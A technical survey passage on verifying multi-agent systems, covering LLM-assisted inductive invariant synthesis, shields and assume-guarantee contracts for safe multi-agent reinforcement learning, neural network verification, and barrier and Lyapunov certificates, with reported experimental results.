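An invariant can also refer to all agents at once without fixing their number. For example, "for all different agents i and j, i and j do not both hold a token" means that there is at most one token. To check a handover, the prover considers at most four agents, however many there are in the system: the sender, the receiver and two arbitrary agents i and j that might violate the condition afterwards.

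Such invariants are the usual way to verify distributed protocols, in which many computers have to agree on something, but they are hard to find. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose the parts of the invariant one at a time. Their program takes a small instance of the protocol and looks for a state that satisfies the current conditions but leads to a violation in one step. It traces this state back as far as it can and asks the model for conditions that exclude the states it found. Model checkers discard any condition that is false in a reachable state or fails the program's induction check. The program repeats this until the remaining conditions form an inductive invariant for the small instance.

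One example is a protocol in which computers vote on whether to complete a transaction, and a coordinator tells them all to commit or abort. When asked for the whole invariant at once, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 44 attempts. It often included the condition that the coordinator orders an abort only if some computer has not voted yes. This is false, because the coordinator may also order an abort if a computer crashes after all of them have voted yes. When the program divided the search into single states, the same model needed two calls, and the search took 171 seconds.

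The method found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test. Claude alone solved 23, and the best of four older tools solved 26. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash in place of Claude, the method still solved 27.

An invariant that works for a small instance may fail for a larger one. If the language model finds no usable condition, the program can exclude the bad states it has found so far. This guarantees an answer for the small instance, but a list of bad states for three computers doesn't cover the states of four. Cao and colleagues therefore proved each invariant again for any number of computers, using a proof system for Lamport's specification language TLA+. AI agents wrote most of these proofs. The proofs succeeded for all 29 invariants, so the protocols, as described in TLA+, are safe at every size.

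Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, used contracts to search for inductive invariants. They divide a system into components, give each a contract, and prove each contract with its own inductive invariant. Together, these invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system at every size. In their simplified version of the voting protocol, one component is the coordinator and the other contains all the voting computers. The voters will never disagree about the outcome if the coordinator orders a commit only after everyone is ready and never orders both a commit and an abort. The coordinator can guarantee both conditions by itself. Dividing the system by role keeps the number of contracts at two, however many voters there are.

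With some human help, their method also found an invariant for an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. No automatic tool could do this at the time.

### Mixed, open and changing populations

Cutoff proofs are the first to fail when agents differ. Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem covers copies of one program, so it does not apply to agents from several makers, or to agents whose instructions include their own number or the size of the group and whose behaviour depends on it. Differences between agents also weaken the symmetry argument for neighbourhoods. If one agent in a ring runs a different program, this affects its neighbours, then their other neighbours, and so on round the ring. Only agents at the same distance from the odd one are still certain to have matching invariants.

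If the agents fall into a few types, the prover can describe each type once and allow any number of agents of each, as *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) does. If the agents are all different, it is better to leave their programs out of the proof and model each one as an agent that may do anything the contract allows. These model agents are identical, and each real agent refines its model, so a safety proof for the model covers any mixture of agents that satisfy the contract. The token and lock proofs already have this form, so they hold without change. A cutoff can still be used only if the contract itself meets the cutoff theorem's conditions.

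Open contact, in which any agent may deal with any other, mainly affects neighbourhood proofs, because every agent then has n − 1 possible neighbours. The lock proof holds only if every pair that could conflict shares a lock. If identical agents meet in pairs, the prover can instead just count how many are in each local state. A meeting always changes these counts by fixed amounts, and Bloem and colleagues report that both safety and liveness are then decidable. If one agent can broadcast to everyone, safety is still decidable but liveness is not. If broadcasts reach only nearby agents, even safety is generally undecidable in networks that can contain arbitrarily long chains of agents, because the chains can store the counters of a two-counter machine.

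The token invariant still holds when any agent can contact any other, because a handover between two agents leaves the sum at 1. It also holds when agents choose who receives the token, although allowing that choice makes the general verification problem undecidable.

The ring cutoffs don't cover agents that join or leave, because the theorem compares rings whose size stays fixed during a run. An invariant can cover them if the model treats joining and leaving as steps and the prover checks that these steps also preserve the invariant. In the token ring, a new agent must arrive without a token, and a departing agent must first hand over any token it holds. In the lock example, a departing agent must release its locks, and a new one must share a lock with each neighbour before either edits. Such proofs are possible for realistic systems. The hardest protocol that Cao and colleagues verified,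 MongoLoglessDynamicRaft, manages changes to the group of computers that run it. Finding its invariant took 75 minutes, and none of the older tools found one.

When an agent is updated, the old version leaves and a new one arrives. The token and lock proofs still apply if the new version takes over the old one's token or locks and its contract refines the old contract. A cutoff proof has to be repeated for the new program, which may be quick, but checking each version separately does not cover the period when both are running. For example, a road is safe if all cars keep left or all keep right, but not if half keep left and half keep right. Companies often update agents gradually, so the mixed population needs its own proof. The same applies to certificates trained on a few agents and then used on many.

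## Keeping learning agents inside their contracts with shields

The proofs for mixed populations model each agent as free to do anything its contract allows, so they apply to a real agent only if it stays within that contract. Nobody can check this by reading a trained network, and a network that is still learning will try actions that the contract forbids. A shield avoids both problems because it leaves the network alone and restricts the agent's choices to actions that cannot lead to a violation.

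The triple {A} M {G} then holds for the shielded agent M whatever policy runs inside it, so a new version of the policy needs no new proof as long as it runs behind the same shield.

### Computing a shield

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard method. It requires a model that lists the states, the actions available in each state, and every outcome that each action may have. Where something else influences the outcome, such as the wind or another vehicle, the method treats it as an opponent. A program starts with the unsafe states and works backwards:

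D₀ = the unsafe states
Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with every state in which each available action has some possible outcome in Dₖ

It stops when a round adds nothing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. Every state in the region has at least one such action.

The program removes a state only if none of the agent's actions there is safe, because the agent can decline a bad action. The search for an inductive invariant differs in that it removes a state after finding a single bad step from it.

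Suppose a car with a maximum speed of 3 is driving towards a wall. In each step it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1, or keeps it the same, and then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if its distance from the wall falls to 0 or below.

- The first round adds the states in which even braking leads straight to a crash: speed 2 at distance 1, and speed 3 at distance 1 or 2.
- The second round adds speed 3 at distance 3, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 1.
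- The third round adds nothing.

A car with speed 2 at distance 6 must therefore not accelerate. Accelerating would bring it to speed 3 at distance 3, and it would then crash within two steps whatever it did.

A shield can either give the policy a list of allowed actions, called a mask, before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action with an allowed one afterward. Könighofer and colleagues warn that replacement can disturb training unless the algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent actually took. Both kinds of shield work from the start of training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to cause some violations before it can learn to avoid them.

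### What separate masks lose

The simplest way to shield several agents is to treat them as one agent whose actions are joint actions. This central shield needs every agent's intended action, so the agents must communicate before each step. Its size also grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) reduces the size by giving each region of the environment its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. This method still requires communication, and the shields are not much smaller if many agents meet in one region.

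If each agent has its own mask, the agents need not communicate, but the masks may also block good behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Omar Adalat, Edwin Hamel-De le Court and Francesco Belardinelli, shows this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. The agents could be two cars at a crossing, where 1 means driving in and 0 means waiting.

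A central shield allows the other three joint actions. Separate masks can't do this, because they always allow every combination of the actions they contain:

| Agent 1 may choose | Agent 2 may choose | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | all four, including the unsafe (1,1) |
| 0 | 0 | (0,0) |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | (0,0) and (1,0) |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | (0,0) and (0,1) |

If each mask has to be safe against anything the other agent might do, only (0,0) remains, and neither car ever moves. The team then loses (1,0), which is safe, even if that action earns the highest reward. Giving one agent the right of way keeps two of the three safe joint actions, the most possible with separate masks here. But both agents must know in advance which one has the right of way. Researchers have found three ways to settle this.

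### Splitting a central shield

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first compute a central shield and then divide it among the agents. For each state of the shield and each observation, their program picks one safe joint action and gives each agent its part. It then tries to add more actions, one agent and one action at a time, and accepts an action only if every joint action this would allow is safe.

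At the crossing, suppose the program starts from (0,0). Adding 1 to the first agent's mask would allow (1,0), which is safe, so the program accepts it. Adding 1 to the second agent's mask would then allow (0,1) and (1,1), so the program rejects it, and the first agent has the right of way. If the program had started from (0,1), the second agent would have it. This choice doesn't depend on the reward, so the program may give the right of way to the agent that benefits less from it.

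A shield's decisions may also depend on past events, so each agent has to track the shield's state without knowing what the other agents did. The program therefore rejects an action if the agents could no longer tell the shield's state from their next observation.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents that had to swap places on four grid maps without colliding. Each agent had five actions, so there were 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average, and the separate masks allowed 22.07. Computing the central shield took about five minutes, and splitting it into masks took less than 30 seconds. Agents with either shield never collided in the tests and mostly earned similar rewards. Without a shield, agents on one map averaged 12.3 violations per 100 complete test runs.

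The method still begins with a central shield. Even for these two agents, that shield had 71,130 states before the program removed redundant ones.

### Relying on others in a fixed order

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Asger Horn Brorholt, Kim Larsen and Christian Schilling, uses no central shield. Its main example is a line of cars. Each second, a car can brake, coast or accelerate, and it must keep its gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres.

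No shield can enforce a car's promise to keep a safe gap to the car in front if there is another car behind it. The car behind might hit it, which in this model stops both cars and leaves them uncontrollable. The car that was hit then can't avoid the car in front if that car reverses.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by starting with the last car, which has no car behind it, so its shield can keep its gap safe without relying on any other car. The next car assumes that the last car won't hit it and guarantees that it won't hit the car in front, and so on up the line. If one car's shield fails, the cars behind it keep their guarantees, because they rely only on cars further back. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, each car relied on the cars ahead of it.

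To compute each agent's shield, the program removes from the model all behaviour that would break earlier agents' guarantees, keeps only the variables this agent can observe, and then computes an ordinary shield. An observation counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Without this condition, both cars at the crossing could get the mask "0 or 1".

Computing separate shields was much faster than computing a central one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. Computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds with the same maximum gap of 200 metres. When they lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. All the controlled cars have the same task, so the same shield worked for the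 nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

The other case study is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a storage tank. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier can't cover the highest possible demand. Its guarantee therefore assumes that the units that feed it won't run empty either. Three units have only outside suppliers and can guarantee this without relying on other units. The others rely on units earlier in the order. Computing all the shields took less than one second.

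In the plant, training the agents in order of dependence produced a policy with a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled every unit. In the line of cars, where larger gaps increased the cost, the lowest cost from sequential learning was 26,435. An unshielded method achieved 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

Someone has to write the guarantees and choose the order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding the guarantees "an art" and leave automating it to later work.

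### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues drop the fixed order, so each agent may rely on every other agent's promise. A program certifies the whole set of promises in five steps before training starts. In one possible contract for the crossing, agent 2 always chooses 0 and agent 1 promises nothing.

1. **Obligations.** Each agent receives an obligation, which must be a safety property. The program checks that the obligations together imply the safety property of the whole system. Here they do, because (1,1) can't occur if agent 2 always chooses 0.
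2. **Monitors.** The program turns each obligation into a monitor, a small automaton that follows the run and enters a "bad" state as soon as nothing can repair the violation. It never leaves that state. The monitor for agent 2 needs only two states, "kept" and "bad". An obligation such as "stay on the plate until the runner reaches the goal" needs a third, for the time after the runner has arrived.
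3. **Product.** The program combines the environment with all the monitors. A state of this product consists of a state of the environment and one state of each monitor.
4. **Region.** The program looks for the largest set of product states in which the agents can stay by using separate masks:

   W₀ = all product states
   Wₖ₊₁ = the product states in which no monitor is bad and some choice of non-empty masks, one per agent, leads only into Wₖ

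"Leads only into Wₖ" means that every combination of allowed actions, with every possible outcome, ends in Wₖ. The sets shrink until they reach a stable set W. At the crossing, W contains the states where agent 2's monitor is in "kept".
5. **Projection.** For each state in W, the program picks one suitable combination of masks and gives each agent its own mask. At the crossing, agent 1 gets "0 or 1" and agent 2 gets "0".

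The contract is certified if the obligations imply the safety property and the starting state lies in W.

The soundness proof is an induction on time. The run starts in W. Suppose it is in W at time t. Every agent picks an action from its own mask, so the joint action is one that the program checked, and every possible next state is in W. The run therefore never leaves W. No monitor is bad in W, so every agent meets its obligation at all times, and the obligations together imply that the system is safe.

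A mask may contain just one action. If a central shield could keep all the monitors out of their bad states from some state, it would have at least one safe joint action there, and the program could give each agent its part of that action as its only choice. So although separate masks reduce the agents' choices within a state, W is as large as the winning region of a central shield for the same obligations.

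Certification produces a library of safe contracts, and training selects among them. After the agents train under one contract for five or ten episodes, the program picks the contract with the best recent team reward, usually adding a bonus for contracts it has seldom tried. Adalat and colleagues prove that restricting the agents to the library loses no reward if some contract in it allows the best safe policy, but they do not prove that training will find that contract or policy. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts without shields and trains each agent until it completes its subtask with a required probability.

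### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments, running each setting three times for a million steps. The variants included unshielded agents, agents with ordinary separate masks, agents under a central shield, and two versions of their own method. The table shows how many contracts the program considered, how many it certified, and how many of the certified contracts required more than the safety property itself.

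| Environment | What must never happen | Considered | Certified | Stricter than the safety property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | A gap between cars becomes too small or too large | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | An agent's reserved route is blocked | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | Trains deadlock on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | An agent tries to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
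| Pressure Plate | The runner's way back is cut off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE (a warehouse) | An empty robot stays in the way of one with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, ordinary separate masks can't enforce the safety property, because each mask would have to be safe whatever the other agents do. An agent in Connector, for example, can't force another agent off its route. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner can't stop the others from stepping off, so the researchers gave the ordinary shield a stricter rule that kept the runner away from the doors. The certified contract requires the other two to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

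In the other three environments, ordinary masks exist, but agents with contracts earned higher rewards, close to those of agents under a central shield.

Foraging shows how a stricter contract can help. Two agents stand next to food that neither can lift alone. They are safe if both lift or neither does, but if only one lifts, the attempt fails. Separate masks must therefore either force both to lift or forbid both from lifting. Among safe masks, the program selects those that allow the most actions. Without a further obligation, it would forbid lifting, because this leaves each agent five actions instead of one. The agents would be safe but would never collect any food. An obligation to lift together can rule out that choice.

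Only six of the 847 certified contracts were stricter than the safety property, so the total is a poor measure of how many useful promises the search found. None of the six were in RWARE, so the advantage over ordinary masks there must have come from choosing the masks jointly rather than from extra promises.

The method of Melcer and colleagues also chooses masks jointly, but it was not among the 15 variants. It always leaves the agents at least one safe joint action, so it might have worked in the three environments where ordinary masks fail, if the agents could track the shield's state. The experiments therefore do not show whether contracts are better than a split central shield. They also involved only two or three controlled agents, and the reported training times exclude the time to build the library.

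### What the theorem requires

A shield needs **a faithful finite model**, which must include every outcome that can really occur and correctly record every fact that the obligations mention. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. Even for toy environments, Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis try to learn shields when nobody has supplied a model or a safety property.

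There may also be no shield for a faithful model. If every action has some tiny chance of disaster, the backward search removes every state. Some shields therefore allow an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within a limit by acting safely afterwards. However, this does not limit the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a limit of 10% over four steps, in which a safe action is always available and another action carries a 10% risk. The shield allows the risky action each time, because the agent could act safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

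The induction assumes that every agent has a shield and takes only actions its mask allows. An agent without a shield can take the system out of W, and the other agents' masks are undefined outside W.

Each agent has to find its mask from what it has observed, even though the masks depend on the state of the whole product. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks don't allow.

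In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested shields for agents that see only their surroundings. Each agent tracks the situations it might be in and takes only actions allowed in all of them, but sometimes no such action exists. Yang and Yoshida put three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and let them choose at random among the allowed actions. When the agents could see one cell in each direction, the more permissive of two shields ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. When they could see two cells, this fell to 2.2%. The stricter shield never ran out, but it often made agents stay where they were, and all three reached their targets in less than 1% of runs. No shielded agents collided in any of the tests.

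The agents must also take their masks from the same certified choice. Suppose each agent at the crossing uses the masks that give that agent the right of way. Each mask comes from a correct certificate, but together the masks allow (1,1).

**Contracts change only between episodes.** The same mismatch can occur if the agents change contracts at slightly different times. Even if they all change at once, the current state may lie outside the new contract's region. Adalat and colleagues therefore allow changes only when the environment resets to a starting state that the new certificate covers. A fleet of delivery robots that runs continuously never resets, so its operator would have to create an opportunity to change contracts, for instance by first bringing all the robots into a state that the new certificate covers.

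### In what sense the proof is circular

Adalat and colleagues describe their method as circular assume-guarantee reasoning because each agent may assume that all the others meet their obligations. The description fits the finished system, in which every agent relies on the others at runtime without communicating with them.

The certification, however, computes one set W for the whole system and shows that every allowed step stays inside it. W is an ordinary inductive invariant, and the proof never derives one agent's obligation from assumptions about the others. The method needs no one-step delay between an agent's assumption and its guarantee, because a single program chooses all the masks for a state together.

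Without that program, each maker might compute its agent's mask assuming that the other agent will keep out of the way. At the crossing, both agents would then get the mask "0 or 1", and both might drive in.

The main examples in the paper do not need mutual reliance. At the crossing, agent 2 can always choose 0 on its own, and agent 1 relies on that choice. In Pressure Plate, the two agents on the plates can stay there whatever the runner does. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered rule could use the same promises. Foraging does need mutual reliance, because each agent may lift only if the other lifts in the same step, so neither promise can come first.

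Central certification brings back the state explosion problem, and the program has to reanalyse the whole product for each candidate contract. Brorholt and colleagues' method scales much better because it computes each shield on a small part of the system, but it can't handle loops.

The party that certifies the contracts also needs less information than a direct proof about the agents would require. It must know the environment and each agent's available actions, but not the agents' policies. Several makers could therefore keep their networks secret and retrain them at any time, as long as they all used masks from the same certifier.

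## Checking trained networks against their contracts

A shield makes an agent keep its contract by blocking its bad choices. The alternative is to show that the network never makes a bad choice. The agent then needs no filter at runtime, but the result holds for only one set of weights, so every retrained version needs a new check.

Researchers have tried to show that a trained network meets its contract by verifying the network itself, verifying a simpler copy of it, or training the network together with a function that certifies its safety.

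### Pushing bounds through the layers

For a single decision, a network's contract has the form "if the inputs lie in this region, the output meets this condition". *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed using such contracts to include networks in larger proofs.

Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. A verifier can't try every input, so it starts with the range of each input and works out the possible range of each neuron's value, layer by layer.

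Suppose the payer is a tiny network whose input x is the order in thousands of euros. If the planner keeps its promise H, x lies between 0 and 10. The network has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 5), and pays y = 1.2a − 0.6b. Since a lies between 0 and 10 and b between 0 and 5, y is at most 1.2 × 10 − 0.6 × 0 = 12. Payments do stay within the limit of 10, but this bound is too loose to prove it. It combines a = 10 with b = 0, which can't happen because both neurons depend on the same x, and b is 5 when a is 10.

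Verifiers avoid much of this loss by using formulas as bounds. Since b is at least x − 5, y is at most 1.2x − 0.6(x − 5) = 0.6x + 3. For x up to 10, this is at most 9, which proves the contract.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, for example into orders below and above €5,000, and bounds each part separately. It can also treat a neuron's positive and negative cases separately, but each such split may double the number of cases, so the verifier runs out of time or memory on large networks. It may also return "unknown" without determining whether the network satisfies its contract.

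To extend a proof about single decisions to whole traces, the prover needs an inductive invariant. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, by Zhou and Tripakis, uses one to prove safety for traces of any length when the network has no memory of its own.

### Contracts inside a single network

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) applies assume-guarantee reasoning within one network. Its program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into consecutive parts and looks for a condition at each cut that the earlier part guarantees and the later part can assume. An existing verifier checks one part at a time, which takes much less memory than checking the whole network at once.

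In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −2 and 2 and between −1 and 1, and the output y₁ must always exceed y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network at a layer with two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and tries these ranges:

| How CoVeNN gets the ranges | n₁ | n₂ | Does the first part guarantee them? | Are they enough for the second part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, loose bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | yes | no |
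| Values found by sampling | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | no | – |
| Something in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | no | – |
| Correction after the failed check | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | yes | yes |

The check in the third row failed because the verifier could not show that n₁ ≥ −3. It did show that n₁ falls below −3 by at most 1, so CoVeNN can correct the bound to n₁ ≥ −4. CoVeNN therefore passes only proven ranges on to the next part.

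Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties of seven image-processing networks, allowing an hour for each property on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. CoVeNN proved 95 of them, while the two leading verifiers proved 14 and 11 on their own. Neither proved any property of a network with more than 20 layers. For the largest network, with 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties. When CoVeNN can't prove a property, it returns "unknown" and gives no counterexample.

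The properties were about robustness, for example that small changes to an image never change how the network classifies it. None of the networks was an agent's policy. Information flows only one way through these networks, so the proofs can be done in order, each relying only on earlier ones. CoVeNN reduces the computation needed to check each agent separately, but verifying two agents that rely on each other still requires a sound circular rule.

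### Policies with a memory

Agents that see only part of their surroundings often need memory. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. A proof has to cover every hidden state the agent might have in a given situation, but ordinary bounds also include many that no history can produce.

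Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that calculating exactly how many of the possible hidden states lead to a forbidden action is intractable in general. Their program, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share instead:

1. It records which hidden states occur in which situations during training, and trains a classifier to recognise the ones that can occur.
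2. For the situation in question, it generates random hidden states and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
3. It runs the policy on them and reports the share that lead to a forbidden action, with a margin of error and a confidence level.

For an agent with 8 hidden units on an 8 × 8 grid, RNN-ProVe estimated a share of 13.4% in 0.02 seconds, while an exhaustive method took 1,051 seconds and found 13.0%. On a 16 × 16 grid, with 12 units, the exhaustive method did not finish within 45 minutes. The classifier is essential because most random hidden states never occur in practice. Leaving it out on a 4 × 4 grid raised the estimate from 1.4% to 23.9%.

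These figures are not accident rates, because they give every accepted hidden state the same weight, however rarely it occurs.

Marzari and Marchesini also tested two agents whose task was to push a box together. Each agent had to push whenever it stood in front of the box. With 16 hidden units per agent, the estimated share of violations was 1.2%, and with 32 units it was 1.7%. The margins of error were 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points, so the true shares could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimates.

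RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the worse result. The check leaves out the partner, but the partner's behaviour during training influenced which hidden states the program recorded. If the partner's maker updates it, the first agent may reach hidden states that the classifier would reject as impossible. The estimate therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the partner keeps behaving as it did in training.

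### Verifying a simpler copy

If a network is too complicated to verify, one can train a simpler program to imitate it and verify that program instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for teams of three to seven simulated drones. The drones searched a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and sent each other messages chosen from 128 codes.

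Farooq and Iqbal ran the trained networks for 1,000 episodes and recorded 100,000 situations with the action chosen in each. They then fitted a decision tree for each drone. Each tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. They translated the trees into a finite model and used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probabilities of various events.

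With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new situations, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. This required 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target; with only the raw observations, agreement was 78.2%. Agreement was also lower, at 84.7% and 86.3%, for two other kinds of network whose messages were lists of continuous numbers rather than codes.

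A joint model of all the drones would have been too large, so Farooq and Iqbal modelled two at a time and added up the collision probabilities of all pairs. This took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven, and they expect that the problem will have to be broken down further for teams of more than seven or eight. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. The calculated probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

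That probability belongs to the trees. An episode can last 200 steps, so at a disagreement rate of 2.1%, a drone's tree and network would choose different actions about four times per episode. One different action might cause a collision, or lead to situations that never came up in the recordings. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + number of steps × disagreement rate
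= 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

As the paper acknowledges, a bound above 1 is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The bound would stay below 1% only if the tree and the network disagreed in at most 0.0035% of situations, and even then it would account for only one drone's disagreements.

The evidence about the networks comes from simulating them directly. Over 10,000 episodes, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. One likely reason the rates are close is that only 7% of the disagreements between the networks and the trees happened when another drone was nearby. The simulation would be equally good evidence about the networks without the trees. The trees add a policy that people can read and a model in which they can vary the starting positions.

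*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues) separates the two proofs needed to verify a network through a simpler copy, one that the simpler network is correct and one that the simplification is valid. A decision tree could be a valid simplification if each of its answers were a set of permitted actions and a verifier proved that the network always chooses from that set. The network would then refine the tree, so a safety proof for the tree would also cover the network.

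The model's representation of the other drones has a similar gap. When Farooq and Iqbal check a pair, they represent the rest of the team with statistics from 1,000 further episodes, whereas an assume-guarantee proof would use contracts. They estimate that this could change each pair's collision probability by up to 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points in total for the 21 pairs among seven drones. Added to the calculated risk of 0.41% for seven drones, this gives a worst-case total of about 2.1%, which exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the result would still be well below it. They suggest using contracts in future, for example a promise that a drone within distance 3 sends a warning with at least 90% probability.

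### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The third approach is to train the policy together with a certificate, a function whose value shows that the system stays safe. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. h ≥ 0 in every starting state;
2. h < 0 in every dangerous state;
3. whenever h ≥ 0, dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. The third condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches 0, and not at all at 0. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant for a system that moves continuously.

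For a car driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the car's stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 4 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. If it accelerates at a rate a, then dh/dt = −20(1 + a/4). With α(h) = h, the third condition allows the following:

| Distance to the wall | h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 20 | keep its speed |
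| 60 m | 10 | brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 0 | brake as hard as it can |

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) is about *control* barrier functions, which require only that some available action satisfies the third condition. Such a function can serve as a shield. To certify a policy without a shield, the prover must also show that the policy always picks an action that satisfies the condition.

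While barrier functions prove safety, a Lyapunov function V can prove that a system eventually gets close to its goal and stays there. V is 0 at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. If dV/dt ≤ −cV for some positive c, V shrinks at least exponentially. With c = 0.1 per second, for example, it halves at least every seven seconds.

Such functions are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so researchers train a network to represent them. Training penalises the network for every sampled state that violates a condition. Even if the penalty falls to zero, states between the samples may still violate a condition, so the function is not a valid certificate until someone proves that the conditions hold for all states.

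Vertovec and colleagues call this proof the main bottleneck. Because the third condition depends on how steeply h changes, they propagate linear bounds through the network for its slope as well as its value. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ReLU networks, so a program can also show that a proposed barrier function is wrong.

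### Certificates for several agents

*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own barrier function, which depends on the agent's state and on the neighbours it can see. The paper calls these functions a "contract among agents" and proves that no agents collide if every agent always satisfies the conditions on its barrier function.

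In one study, researchers trained eight agents, then copied the trained networks to test up to 1,024 agents, and collision rates were low. But they checked the certificates only by testing, and they say they cannot guarantee complete safety because the conditions may fail in situations outside the training samples.

Each agent's third condition also depends on how its neighbours move. During training, these neighbours were other agents learning by the same method, so the agent learned to satisfy its condition around them. There is no written assumption specifying how another maker's agents must behave. A drone that approaches faster than those in training could make the condition fail even if the trained agent acts exactly as before.

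Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, point out that GCBF+, a later method that uses graph networks, still lacks formal verification. To verify their own method, they train the policies, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions together, then use the verifier Marabou to search for states that violate the conditions. They add any violations to the training data and repeat until Marabou finds none.

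Their conditions allow agents to disturb each other within limits. For two agents, the Lyapunov conditions might be:

dV₁/dt ≤ −3V₁ + V₂
dV₂/dt ≤ V₁ − 3V₂

Each agent can push the other's value up, but adding the two lines shows that V₁ + V₂ shrinks at a rate of at least 2(V₁ + V₂). Both agents therefore reach their goals even though each relies on the other. If the 3s were 0.5s, the sum could grow, and this argument would not show that the agents reach their goals.

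The barrier conditions rely on the same argument that makes circular proofs sound. When an agent's barrier function h reaches 0, it cannot fall further as long as no neighbour's h is negative, so no agent can be the first to leave the safe region. If one agent does leave, its neighbours may lose their guarantees.

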